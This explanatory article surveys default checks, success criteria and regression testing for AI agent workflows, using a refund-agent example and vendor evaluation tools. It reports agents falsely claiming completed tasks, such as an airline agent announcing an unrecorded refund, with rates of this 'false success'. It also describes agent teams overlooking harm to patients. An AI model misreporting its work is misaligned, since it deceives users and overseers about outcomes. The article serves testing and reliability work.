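# Default behavioural checks for AI agent workflows: success criteria, run checks and regression tests that need no custom work

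## What a workflow is and what a default check can use

An AI agent workflow is a multi-step job in which a large language model decides which software tools to call and what to do with the results. Companies use them to change flight bookings, answer support requests, issue refunds and write code. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) represents a workflow as a tuple, A = (π, T, μ, ω), where π is the prompt containing the instructions, T is the set of tools, μ is the model, including its version and sampling settings, and ω is the orchestration logic, the code that controls how the job moves from one step to the next. A change to any of the four may change how the workflow behaves.

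A check is a rule that passes or fails one execution of the workflow. Writing checks by hand for each workflow takes time and a clear idea of what that workflow should do. A default check is one that a team can attach without writing any rule or expected answer for the workflow. Ordinary software has had such checks for decades. For example, a testing tool can report a crash without anyone specifying that the program should not crash. Agent workflows often go wrong without crashing, so a default check has to use whatever else the workflow already contains.

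### Task, run, trace and outcome

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 engineering article by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A *task* is one test case, consisting of a starting state, a request, and a way to tell success from failure. A *run* is one attempt at a task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). Testers make several runs of each task because a model's output varies. The *trace*, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the ordered record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, arguments and results. The *outcome* is the state of the outside world when the run ends.

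Anthropic illustrates the difference between a trace and an outcome with a flight-booking agent that ends its run with the message "Your flight has been booked". The message is part of the trace, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Agents often claim to have completed tasks that they failed, which is known as *false success*. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that announced an updated reservation and a $686 refund, but the database had no record of them. On τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, Advani classed 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs as false successes. In telecom, where the simulated customer could verify the state independently, the figure was 3%. The problem persists in newer agents. In the robot-control tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents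 Claude Code and Codex ended 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed runs by claiming completion.

Formal definitions can hide the problem. Bhardwaj defines an evaluator as a function of the input and the final output, so an evaluator built strictly to that definition receives the word "booked" but not the database. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding broken business rules, includes the environment's starting and resulting states in the trace. Anthropic keeps trace and outcome separate, which makes it natural to compare them.

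An *oracle* is whatever decides if observed behaviour is correct, such as a stored answer, a rule, a model or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines two properties of oracles that apply directly to agent workflows. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound check passes bad runs. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete check fails good runs. For example, when Anthropic tested a Claude model on a science benchmark, the grading expected 96.124991… and penalised the answer 96.12. Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general have both properties. They also allow an oracle to be partial, as most default checks are, which means it gives no verdict on some behaviour.

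A *regression* is a fall in how often the workflow behaves acceptably, caused by a change in its prompt, tools, model, control code or environment. One failed run does not establish a regression. Bhardwaj's condition is p_new < p_base − δ, where p_new and p_base are the success rates after and before the change, and δ is the smallest drop that matters. In Bhardwaj's example, the team changes nothing, but its support agent goes from routing 93% of tickets correctly on Monday to 71% on Wednesday because the provider has updated the model without announcing it.

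### The refund workflow

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. It has four tools:

- `find_order` takes an order number and returns the item, price, owner and delivery status, together with an approval field that only a supervisor can set.
- `check_identity` takes a customer number and an email address and returns whether they match.
- `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, moves the money and adds a row to the refunds table.
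- `send_message` takes a customer number and a text.

The prompt contains two rules. Refunds above 100 dollars need approval, and the customer must confirm before the agent issues any refund. Neither rule appears in the code of `issue_refund`, which checks only that the order exists and the amount is positive. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls a tool like this policy-permissive, meaning that it executes any well-formed call, including one that the shop's policy forbids.

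Here is the trace of a good run. At the start, order 4417 is for a delivered kettle that cost 64 dollars. The order belongs to customer 208, and the refunds table has no row for it.

1. A request arrives: the kettle came broken and the customer wants the money back. It includes the order number and an email address.
2. The agent calls `find_order` with order 4417. The result gives the kettle, 64 dollars, customer 208, and an empty approval field.
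3. The agent calls `check_identity` with customer 208 and the email address. They match.
4. The agent offers a refund of 64 dollars to the original card and asks for confirmation.
5. The customer confirms.
6. The agent calls `issue_refund` with order 4417 and 64 dollars. The result is a refund number and the status "processed".
7. The agent calls `send_message` to tell customer 208 that the refund is on its way.

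The outcome is one new row in the refunds table and one sent message, with everything else as it was.

Small changes to this trace produce quite different faults. If step 6 returns a timeout and step 7 stays the same, the agent has promised a refund that may or may not have gone through, and the only way to find out is to check the refunds table. If steps 4 and 5 are deleted instead, the refund and the message are the same as in the good run, but the agent has paid out without confirmation, and a check that reads only the outcome will pass it. The second kind of fault is common. In tests by Quan and colleagues on airline, retail and telecom agents, about 60% of the runs that broke a business rule left no sign of it in the final state.

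### What every workflow already has

The refund workflow comes with a good deal of material that nobody assembled for testing.

| Material | In the refund workflow | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tool schemas | Names and types of each tool's arguments | Every call has valid arguments, and every result has its declared form |
| Prompt | The approval and confirmation rules | A program can draft rules on which calls the agent may make, and when |
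| Traces | The seven steps above | Calls happen in a sensible order, without pointless repeats or ignored errors |
| Budgets | Limits on steps, time and money per run | No run exceeds its limits |
| Readable state | Orders, refunds and sent messages | A comparison of before and after shows what the run really changed |
| Earlier versions | Last month's prompt and model, with their saved runs | The same tasks, run on both versions, show whether behaviour got worse |

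Each material has limits that a team will meet early. Tool schemas are the most standardised. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for offering tools to models, a tool definition includes a name and an input schema, and a tool that fails while executing returns a result with an error flag. A default check can therefore test arguments against the input schema immediately. The output schema is optional, so a check on results depends on whether the tool's developer supplied one. Schemas also constrain the format of a value far more than whether it makes sense, so a schema check would accept a refund of 6,400 dollars for the kettle.

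What a trace contains depends on the recording settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is a shared format for traces that is still in development. It has fields for the agent's version, the model, the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and the type of any error, but the text of input messages and system instructions is recorded only if a team opts in. A team that keeps the default settings may be able to count tokens but not look for the customer's confirmation.

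*Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a statement of the remaining budget in the prompt as best-effort, because the agent may ignore it. An external monitor that adds up consumption after each action can halt the run whether or not the agent cooperates. However, the token count for a model call is available only after the call ends, so a run can exceed its limit by one call.

A team can compare a new version of a workflow with earlier ones for almost no effort. Anthropic points out that once a fixed set of tasks exists, the team gets baselines for latency, token use, cost per task and error rate without extra work. However, the comparison misses faults that both versions share. If last month's workflow skipped the confirmation in one run out of ten and the new version does the same, the comparison will show no regression.

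### Three amounts of work

A default check works without the user writing anything. It corresponds to what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, which requires "neither domain knowledge nor a formal specification". They add that such oracles are not universal, since even a crash can be the desired result in a system designed to find crashes. Similarly, in the refund workflow, a check that fails every run containing a tool error would wrongly fail a run in which `check_identity` returns an error because the email address is malformed and the agent asks for a correct one. A better default would fail a run in which `issue_refund` returned an error, no later call succeeded, and the agent still closed the request as done.

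A program drafts a generated check from the prompt, the tool definitions or past runs, and a person only has to accept, correct or reject it. Quan and colleagues write such rules in a Given–When–Then form. A rule for the shop would read: given an order above 100 dollars with an empty approval field, when the customer asks for a full refund, then the agent must not call `issue_refund`. Reviewing this draft takes seconds because it restates the prompt, but other drafts take more thought. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent adds a bag to Bob's reservation at Alice's request and charges Bob's card. The prompt requires the agent to identify the user and the tool requires a reservation number, but no text requires the user to own the reservation. The refund workflow also lacks an ownership rule. A program can propose one from general knowledge of how shops work, but someone at the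 shop then has to decide whether, for example, a husband may return his wife's order.

For the remaining checks, a person must decide what counts as success before anyone can draft the check. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) argues that a full postcondition (a statement of everything that should be true after an action) encodes domain knowledge, and that a system cannot infer it from the tool call alone. In one of its examples, a row should exist after an invoice call with the same invoice number and amount as the call's arguments. A program could probably guess most of that. The other example is harder. After a call that activates a customer, the status should be "active" and the activation time should not be empty. Nothing in the call points to the activation time, so somebody has to know that the business relies on it.

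The shop's open decisions are more ordinary, such as whether a kettle that the customer dropped qualifies, or whether half the price is acceptable for a dented lid. Anthropic's test for a well-specified task is that two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. Where the shop's own staff would disagree, more tooling does not help. Neither does a model judge (a language model that grades runs), because someone still has to decide the question to write the judge's instructions.

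### Two meanings of "guarantee"

An engineer who says that a workflow is guaranteed never to overpay may mean that software blocks any overpayment on every run, or that tests measured a low failure rate with an error bound. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes the same distinction for the word "certified", which can mean either enforcement on every possible stream of actions, provided that the rule's conditions can be evaluated without error, or a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions.

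A rule in the prompt gives neither. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) calls this kind of rule "prompt-only", the lowest of its three levels of assurance, because the program includes the rule in the prompt but never checks that the model followed it. Both rules in the refund workflow start at this level.

To enforce the approval rule, the shop can put a gate in front of `issue_refund`. A gate, as Reddy and colleagues use the term, is a small piece of code that takes the proposed call and the current database state and returns "allow" or "reject" without using a model. This one would reject any amount above 100 dollars while the approval field is empty. It works on requests nobody foresaw and keeps working when the shop changes models. But it enforces only the rule as written, which may be less than the shop intended. For example, two refunds of 70 dollars on one order would both pass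 unless the gate also keeps a running total.

A gate also doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds. When Reddy and colleagues added four gates to an airline agent running on a small model, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, so more than half of the runs still failed. One of the gates was right in only 5% of the cases where it fired. Their gates also let the call through if the gate's own code fails, which is sensible for keeping a service running but means that a gate can't guarantee its rule is enforced. Gates can't enforce some rules at all, such as Ray's example, "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", because the payment has already been made by the time the confirmation is found to be missing. In the shop, a gate can hold back a refund until the customer has confirmed, but it cannot ensure that a message follows the refund.

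The shop can measure success rates for whatever a gate cannot decide. Suppose it wants a success rate of at least 85%, and 45 of 50 test runs succeed. The observed rate is 90%, but in Bhardwaj's worked example the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Because that interval includes 85%, the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than a pass. More runs would narrow the interval, but the result still would not apply to kinds of request that the test tasks leave out, or to next month's model. Even at a true failure rate of 1%, a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month should expect about 100 bad ones.

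## Why tested components do not make a tested workflow

Measuring how often a whole workflow succeeds takes many runs, and testing its parts is not a substitute. Programmers have long tested individual parts of their software with unit tests, which are short programs that call one piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. In the refund workflow, all four tools can pass every unit test while the agent refunds the wrong person.

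### What makes a unit test strong

A typical test of a sorting function always supplies the list 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3. Only one output is right, and the tester can work it out from the function's stated interface without reading the code. The function behaves the same way every time, so a single failure proves a fault, and a pass stays valid until somebody changes the code. A test of a database call needs more preparation but has the same strengths. The tester creates an empty table, inserts an order, reads it back and deletes the table.

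In the refund workflow, each tool has these properties but the agent does not. A tester cannot even fix all of the input, only the customer's opening request, because the customer's later messages depend on the agent's replies.

### What changes when a model chooses the steps

In the good run, the agent looked up the order once and then offered the refund. The run would have been just as good if the agent had also asked what was wrong with the kettle, or looked up the order again just before paying. Deciding which runs count as right is the oracle problem that Barr and colleagues surveyed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a request has a range of acceptable responses. A test that demands the exact trace of the good run will fail other good runs. A looser test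 can pass bad ones. For example, a test that only looks for the word "refund" in the last message will pass a run that ends with "We cannot refund this kettle".

Test results also stop being repeatable in an agent workflow. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and they treat flakiness as a defect to remove. Bhardwaj cites research in which 2–16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. In an agent workflow, the variation comes from the workflow itself, so repairing the test does not help. Developers can lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words, but *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that outputs still vary at low temperatures. Developers therefore have to judge an agent statistically, over repeated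 runs.

Test inputs are also harder to choose for an agent than for ordinary code. A sorting function accepts infinitely many lists, but they fall into a few classes, such as empty, already sorted and containing duplicates, and a tester can explain why one or two examples of each are enough. Nobody has a similar classification for what customers write. Programmers often judge whether they have tested enough by coverage, the share of the code's lines that ran during the tests. Coverage can mislead badly for an agent, because a run that skips the customer's confirmation may execute the same lines as a run that waits for it. The difference is in the text that the model produced. Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted replacement for coverage exists.

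Some of the workflow's rules are written only in prose, and the rule that customers may claim refunds only on their own orders is not written down at all. Suppose a customer gives a stranger's order number, and the agent checks the customer's own number and email address instead of the order owner's. `find_order` returns the right order, `check_identity` correctly reports a match, and `issue_refund` pays the amount in the call. Every tool works as specified, so unit tests of the tools would not catch the error.

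Side effects make whole runs awkward to repeat. After one successful test on order 4417, the refunds table contains a row for it, so the next run starts from a different state. The database test avoided this by deleting its table, but a tester cannot unsend a message or easily recall a payment. Testers usually use a staging environment, a separate copy of the systems with a simulated payment service. Building one that behaves like the real systems takes work. Huo and colleagues report that developers still lack practical tools for tasks that include controlling external services and validating side effects.

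For some systems, engineers can calculate the probability of failure without running tests. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM takes a list of every state a system can be in, with the probability of moving from each state to the next, and computes the chance of ever reaching a bad one. This works well for systems such as a network protocol that is always waiting, sending or retrying. But an agent's next action depends on the whole text of the conversation so far, so each different conversation is a different state. Even 20-word messages from a 1,000-word vocabulary give 10^60 combinations. Bhardwaj considers an explicit model of this kind infeasible for agents. The shop could build a smaller model that tracks only whether the agent has found the order, checked identity and obtained approval. A model checker could then verify the code that guards those steps, but the shop would still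 have to estimate from test runs how often the agent takes each one.

### What the success rates of steps imply about the whole

Suppose a team finds that each of the ten steps in its workflow succeeds 98% of the time. The usual calculation is to multiply the rates, which gives 0.98^10 = 0.817, so every step should succeed in 81.7% of runs. For twenty steps at 95%, the result is 0.95^20 = 0.358, or 35.8%. Multiplying is valid only if the steps fail independently, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the others.

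Unless step failures are independent, the step success rates give only a range for the workflow's success rate. Consider 1,000 runs of the ten-step workflow, in which each step fails 20 times. If every failure falls in a different run, 200 runs fail and 80% succeed. If all the failures fall in the same 20 runs, 98% succeed. In 1,000 runs of the twenty-step workflow, each step fails 50 times. Those 1,000 failures could affect every run or only the same 50, so the workflow's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

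For m steps with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the general rule is:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all steps succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Both are attainable, so narrowing the range requires more information. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that the lower limit for a workflow of m steps is zero whenever the average success rate per step is 1 − 1/m or less, which is 95% for 20 steps.

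The same paper measured how often two agents fail on the same tasks. Two copies of a small model, mistral-small-24b, worked one after the other on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second failed 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time.

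This kind of correlation helps a chain of steps. Multiplying the two agents' success rates predicts that both will succeed on 38.1% of tasks, but both succeeded on 59.7%. For two steps, the true rate minus the product is exactly the covariance of their successes, so the product is too low whenever the steps tend to succeed and fail together. It is too high if they tend to fail on different tasks, for example when one step fails mostly on long messages and the other on short ones.

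Correlated errors are dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the shop has two agents review every refund, and each misses 5% of the bad ones. If their errors were independent, only 0.25% of bad refunds would get past both. If they miss the same refunds, 5% get through, twenty times as many. Using a different model for the second agent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent with Google's gemma-3-12b, both agents failed on the same 33.1% of tasks, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. These are small models with high failure rates, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger ones.

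A step's success rate also depends on the previous step's output. In the same experiments, mistral-small-24b failed 37.2% of the time when it followed another copy of itself, but 5.9% of the time when it followed grok-4.5, a much stronger model. A tester who ran the second agent alone on handwritten inputs might have found a third rate, so it is unclear which rate a team should use in the formula.

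Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a team can still obtain a valid lower bound on joint success without assuming anything about how failures at different steps are related. The team has to run the steps on the same tasks and record how often each step succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together and, preferably, how often each group of three does. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then gives the bound, which is the lowest joint success rate consistent with those rates after allowing for sampling error. In an experiment with four agents and 717 tasks, all four succeeded together on 53.3% of tasks. The bound was 24.6% using single and pair rates, and 41.2% once the rates for groups of three were added.

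The groups of three matter because the success rates of pairs don't determine how often all three components succeed together. In one of the paper's examples, three components each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The joint success rate could then be either 39.2% or 33.0%. A common statistical model of correlated failures gives the higher figure, and more data only narrows the model's uncertainty around it. In a simulation of a system whose true rate was 33.0%, the model's lower bound, which should be correct 95% of the time, was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in just 1% of trials with 2,000.

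The paper's bound avoids that problem, but it holds only for the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that the researchers measured. The number of patterns also doubles with each extra step, which makes the method impractical for a fifty-step workflow. A team that can run all the steps on the same tasks can usually run the whole workflow and count its successes, which is simpler. In the four-agent experiment, a direct count supports a lower limit of about 50% on the success rate, higher than either calculated bound.

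All these figures describe the chance that every step succeeds, which can differ from the chance that the task succeeds. An agent that looks up order 4471 by mistake may get an error, reread the request and try 4417. If an agent repaired half of its failed steps, ten steps at 98% would be as reliable as ten steps at 99%, and the estimate that assumes independent steps would rise from 81.7% to 90.4%. In earlier tests that Bhardwaj and colleagues summarise, seven models recovered from minor rule violations at rates from 17% to 100%, though a failed payment may be harder to repair.

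Errors can also spread. Huo and colleagues describe long runs in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. A task can fail even if no step fails. In the refund run without a confirmation, every tool call the agent made worked.

### When the components are agents

In some workflows, the components are themselves agents that each do part of a job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose a compromise.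 Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a coder agent. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the percentage of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 points lower than the percentage caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested only the single agent could not have predicted either result, and testing a team on one task would have been a poor guide to its results on the other.

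The researchers used a model to read the transcripts and found what they call diffusion of responsibility. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, less often noticed that it would harm patients, and less often tried to fix the harm when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap on the news task less well.

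Requiring a reviewer to approve each module did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the whole system. A team that relies on unit tests has a similar problem, because each part is approved but nobody is responsible for the assembled product. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a coder who could edit any module and whose job was to make the finished system safe. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the two goals to conflict, so the gaps they found reflect different choices as well as mistakes. They also studied only Claude models. But the experiment shows that the same model can make very different choices once its work is divided.

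### What developers test in practice

Developers have mostly tested the parts that suit unit tests. In 2025, Hasan and colleagues studied 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications, and classified a sample of several hundred test functions from each group. In the applications, 39.2% of the tests covered tools and similar resources, 5.0% covered the model, and only around 1% covered prompts. In conventional machine-learning projects, 24–30% of testing effort goes to the model. Hasan and colleagues consider the pattern rational but incomplete, since developers are testing what they can control. Prompts need tests because a provider can update a model and change how it responds to the same words. The study counted unit tests in public code, so it would have missed any prompt testing done on separate evaluation platforms.

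Studies from 2026 find similar gaps. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found few tests for failures that develop over several tool calls. The projects also seldom turned known risks into checks of a whole run. Huo and colleagues cite another 2026 study of open-source projects, in which only 7–8% of tests covered matters such as security, speed and resilience.

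Even the conventional code around the model is often lightly tested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten large projects, including the coding agent OpenHands and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. They focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and runs the tool. The projects' own tests ran an average of 44% of the lines in this code, ranging from 5% to 93%. The researchers also planted small artificial faults in it, and the tests caught 34% of them.

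### What unit tests still do well

That neglected code is a good place to start because it is ordinary software. Xiong and colleagues built a program that writes tests for it, and these tests found 122 bugs in the ten projects. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. The tests caught only 43 of 250 historical bugs, though the best competing test generator caught 2. Much of the difficulty is in setting up a realistic situation, with the right data structures and prior events.

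In the refund workflow, unit tests would suit at least four kinds of code:

- **Tools.** `issue_refund` adds exactly one row to the refunds table and rejects a negative amount.
- **Parsers.** The code that reads the model's output copes with a malformed tool call, a tool that does not exist, and two calls in one message.
- **Permissions.** Only a supervisor's account can set the approval field.
- **Retries.** If the payment service takes the money but times out before replying, trying again does not pay the customer twice.

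Some of these tests need a model's reply as input. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns replies chosen by the tester. This makes the run repeatable, so ordinary assertions work. For example, a tester can set the mock to request a refund for an order that does not exist and check that the code handles the request properly. The test does not measure how often the real model would make that request.

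The shop can also make more of its rules suitable for unit tests by moving them out of the prompt. While the approval rule exists only as an instruction, the shop needs many runs to measure how often the agent follows it. If `issue_refund` enforces the rule, a few quick tests are enough, because each has a fixed input and one right result. With an empty approval field, the tool should accept 100 dollars and refuse 100.01. With approval, it should accept 100.01. If the tool keeps a running total for each order, it should also refuse a second unapproved refund of 70 dollars.

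This works only if every refund goes through that code. Dai and colleagues judged that 152 of the 157 projects they studied gave agents several ways to do similar things, so a control on one might not cover another. If the refund agent could also write to the database directly, it could easily break the rule even if `issue_refund` passed all its tests.

The confirmation rule is harder to move. The shop could add a `confirmed` argument to `issue_refund`, but the model would fill it in, and the shop would still need to know how often the model gets it right. A better design has the customer press a button on the shop's website, which creates a code that `issue_refund` requires. Unit tests can cover the button, the code and the refusal when the code is missing, but not what the agent does after a refusal. It might ask the customer to press the button or say that the refund is on its way.

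## Take stock of what agent platforms already check

Agent platforms come with ready-made checks, so the shop should find out what it already has before writing its own. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is an open-source framework for building agents. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is a hosted service that scores recorded runs. AWS made it generally available on 31 March 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available*, 2026). Microsoft's Agent Framework is a programming library with evaluation functions. UiPath, an automation company, offers evaluations in Flow, its tool for designing workflows.

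Some of these checks work on any run. Others need a reference (a stored example of the right reply or tool calls) or a rubric (a list of yes-or-no statements for a model judge to apply). The entries below come from the vendors' documentation: Google's *Evaluation Criteria*, AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator* and *Dataset schema*, Microsoft's *Evaluation* and UiPath's Flow guide.

| Platform | Criterion | What it reads | What the team supplies | Decided by | Can it fail a run? |
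|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADK | Tool calls, model calls, tokens, duration | Counts and timings | Nothing | Code | No |
| ADK | Tool trajectory | Tool names, arguments, order | Expected calls | Code | Yes |
| ADK | Response match | Final reply | Expected reply | Code | Yes |
| ADK | Final response match, response evaluation | Final reply | Expected reply | Model | Yes |
| ADK | Rubric-based reply, tool use and trajectory | Reply, tool calls or whole conversation | Rubric | Model | Yes |
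| ADK | Hallucinations | Reply, compared with instructions, request and tool results | Nothing | Model | Yes |
| ADK | Safety | Reply | Nothing | Model | Yes |
| ADK | Task success, trajectory quality, tool-use quality | Whole conversation | Nothing | Model | Yes |
| ADK | User simulator quality | Simulated user's messages | Conversation plan and persona | Mostly model | Yes, but it grades the simulated user |
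| AgentCore | Goal success rate | Whole conversation | Nothing; assertions optional | Model | No, score only |
| AgentCore | Correctness | One reply | Nothing; expected reply optional | Model | No, score only |
| AgentCore | Faithfulness, instruction following | Reply, compared with its sources or the system prompt | Nothing | Model | No, score only |
| AgentCore | Helpfulness, relevance, coherence, conciseness, refusal, harmfulness, stereotyping | One reply | Nothing | Model | No, score only |
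| AgentCore | Tool selection, tool parameters | One tool call in its context | Nothing | Model | No, score only |
| AgentCore | Trajectory match (exact, in order, any order) | Tool names only | Expected names | Code | No, score only |
| Agent Framework | Keyword check, tool-called check | Reply or tool names | List of words or tools | Code | Yes |
| Agent Framework | Expected calls present, argument match | Tool names, or names and arguments | Expected calls | Code | Yes |
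| Agent Framework | Relevance, coherence, task adherence, tool call accuracy | Conversation and tool definitions | A judge model | Model | Yes |
| Flow | Contains, exact match, JSON similarity | Output | Expected output | Code | Yes |
| Flow | Semantic similarity, strict JSON similarity, two trajectory judges | Output or steps | Expected output or steps | Model | Yes |
| Flow | Tool arguments, call count, call order, tool output | Tool calls of one step | Expected values | Code | Yes |

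### Google's defaults

By default, ADK reports the number of tool calls, the number of model calls, the tokens used and the time taken for every test. None of these measurements can fail a run. Their status is always "informational", and ADK rejects a configuration that sets a threshold on one. If the refund agent calls `find_order` 400 times, ADK reports the count but doesn't mark it as a failure.

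The numbers are still useful for comparing versions. Google notes that a jump in model calls usually means the agent is looping or replanning. It recommends reading the model-call and token counts alongside the duration to judge whether a change made the agent slower, because server load affects duration. Google calls those counts deterministic for a given input and model, which is too strong for an agent whose steps vary from run to run.

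If a developer specifies no pass criteria, Google's ADK uses two defaults, which *Why evaluate agents* lists as a tool trajectory score of 1.0 and a response match score of 0.8. Both compare the run with a reference, so they require a written or saved example of a good run. ADK's web interface can save a conversation as that example.

To calculate the trajectory score, ADK gives each turn of the conversation 1 if the tool calls match the reference and 0 if they don't, then averages the turns. Its default mode requires the same tools with the same arguments in the same order, and no extra calls. This suits the refund workflow poorly, whatever the order of calls, because one argument of `send_message` is free text. An agent that writes "Your refund is on its way" where the reference has "We have sent your refund" scores 0 for that turn.

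### Why word overlap passes a false reply

Response match uses ROUGE-1, a measure of how many individual words two texts share. MLflow, an open-source tool that can run ADK's criteria, specifies the F-measure version in MLflow's *Google ADK*. For two texts, that works out as:

score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reference + words in the reply)

Suppose the reference is "Your refund has been issued". One agent replies "Your refund has now been issued" and another replies "Your refund has not been issued". Each reply has six words and contains all five words of the reference, so each scores 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. Both pass the default threshold, although they have opposite meanings.

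Correct replies often fail. In Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial built around a customer-service agent, two correct refund replies score 0.56 and 0.62, and two correct replies to other questions score 0.55 and 0.68. All four pass only because the tutorial lowers the threshold to 0.5. No threshold can accept these replies and also reject "Your refund has not been issued", which scores 0.91.

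In the tutorial's paraphrase example, the reference is "The refund has been processed successfully" and the agent replies "I've gone ahead and returned the money to your card". Google gives the score as 0.45 and suggests lowering the threshold to 0.5 or switching to a model judge, but the reply would still fail at 0.5. The real score is also much lower, about 0.12, because the two sentences share only the word "the".

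### Scores and verdicts

AgentCore takes nearly the opposite approach to ADK. Its 13 original built-in evaluators are all model judges, which AWS's *Evaluators* describes as tools that developers can use immediately but can't modify. A developer can therefore score a run without a reference or a rubric. AgentCore has since added matchers for tool sequences, and AWS's *Skill evaluators* describes two more judges for agents that load reusable instruction files.

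The developer gets back a number, a label and an explanation. The sample result in AWS's *Getting started with on-demand evaluation* has a helpfulness score of 0.83 and the label "Very Helpful". The team has to decide which score is too low and write the code that blocks a release. The status field is easy to misread. In AWS's *Dataset evaluations*, "FAILED" means that the service could not call the agent or collect its records, so a run in which the agent refunds the wrong order and scores zero is still marked "COMPLETED".

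Some AgentCore judges also measure something different when the reference is missing. The goal-success evaluator tests whether the run satisfied the assertions supplied. If there are none, the judge infers the user's goals from the conversation, according to *Goal success rate evaluator*, in the documentation of Strands Agents, an agent framework that AgentCore supports. References are unavailable when AgentCore monitors live traffic, as Jinno (2026) notes in *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations*. A goal-success score of 0.95 from the shop's tests, where it supplied assertions, is therefore not comparable with 0.90 from real customers. The need for a reference also varies between evaluators at ServiceNow, which sells software for internal service desks. Its *Reference for agentic evaluations* lists a reference as optional for task completeness, recommended for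 response accuracy and unnecessary for groundedness and coherence.

Microsoft's Agent Framework comes closest to a default that can stop a release. If a developer supplies some requests and a judge model, it evaluates relevance, coherence and task adherence, plus tool call accuracy when the agent's tool definitions are present. One more line of code raises an error if any item failed, which fails an automated build. The framework's four code-based checks need no judge model, but someone has to list the expected words or calls.

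Every evaluator in Flow compares the run with expected values, but a developer can create these by importing an earlier run. The tool-call evaluators work only on a single step, so the shop could use them to test the arguments of `issue_refund` in one step, but not in an evaluation set for the whole flow, where the mistakes of earlier steps show up.

### Platforms that supply the test cases

Every platform in the table also needs test requests, and some vendors now generate those too. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little code, a "quick question set" produces ten questions from the agent's description, instructions and capabilities. A fuller set draws on the agent's knowledge sources or topics, up to a limit of 100 cases. Microsoft makes the expected answer optional. Google's hosted Agent Platform generates test cases and, for each one, pass-or-fail rubrics based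 on the developer's instructions and the tool definitions, according to Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*.

A generated question is only part of a task. A test that asks the refund agent "Can I return my broken kettle?" also needs a delivered kettle in the orders table and a customer who can answer the agent's questions. The simplest customer is a fixed script, which AgentCore replays exactly as written. If the script's second line is "Yes, please" and the agent asks whether the customer would prefer store credit, the test breaks even though the agent made no mistake.

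A simulated user (a language model that plays the customer) avoids this problem and makes the conversation realistic. But it rules out the reference-based checks, which need a stored answer for each turn, because nobody knows in advance how the conversation will go. For this reason, ADK's two default criteria do not support simulated users, and AWS excludes expected replies and expected tool sequences. Most of the criteria left to the shop are model judges.

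### Three faults in the refund workflow

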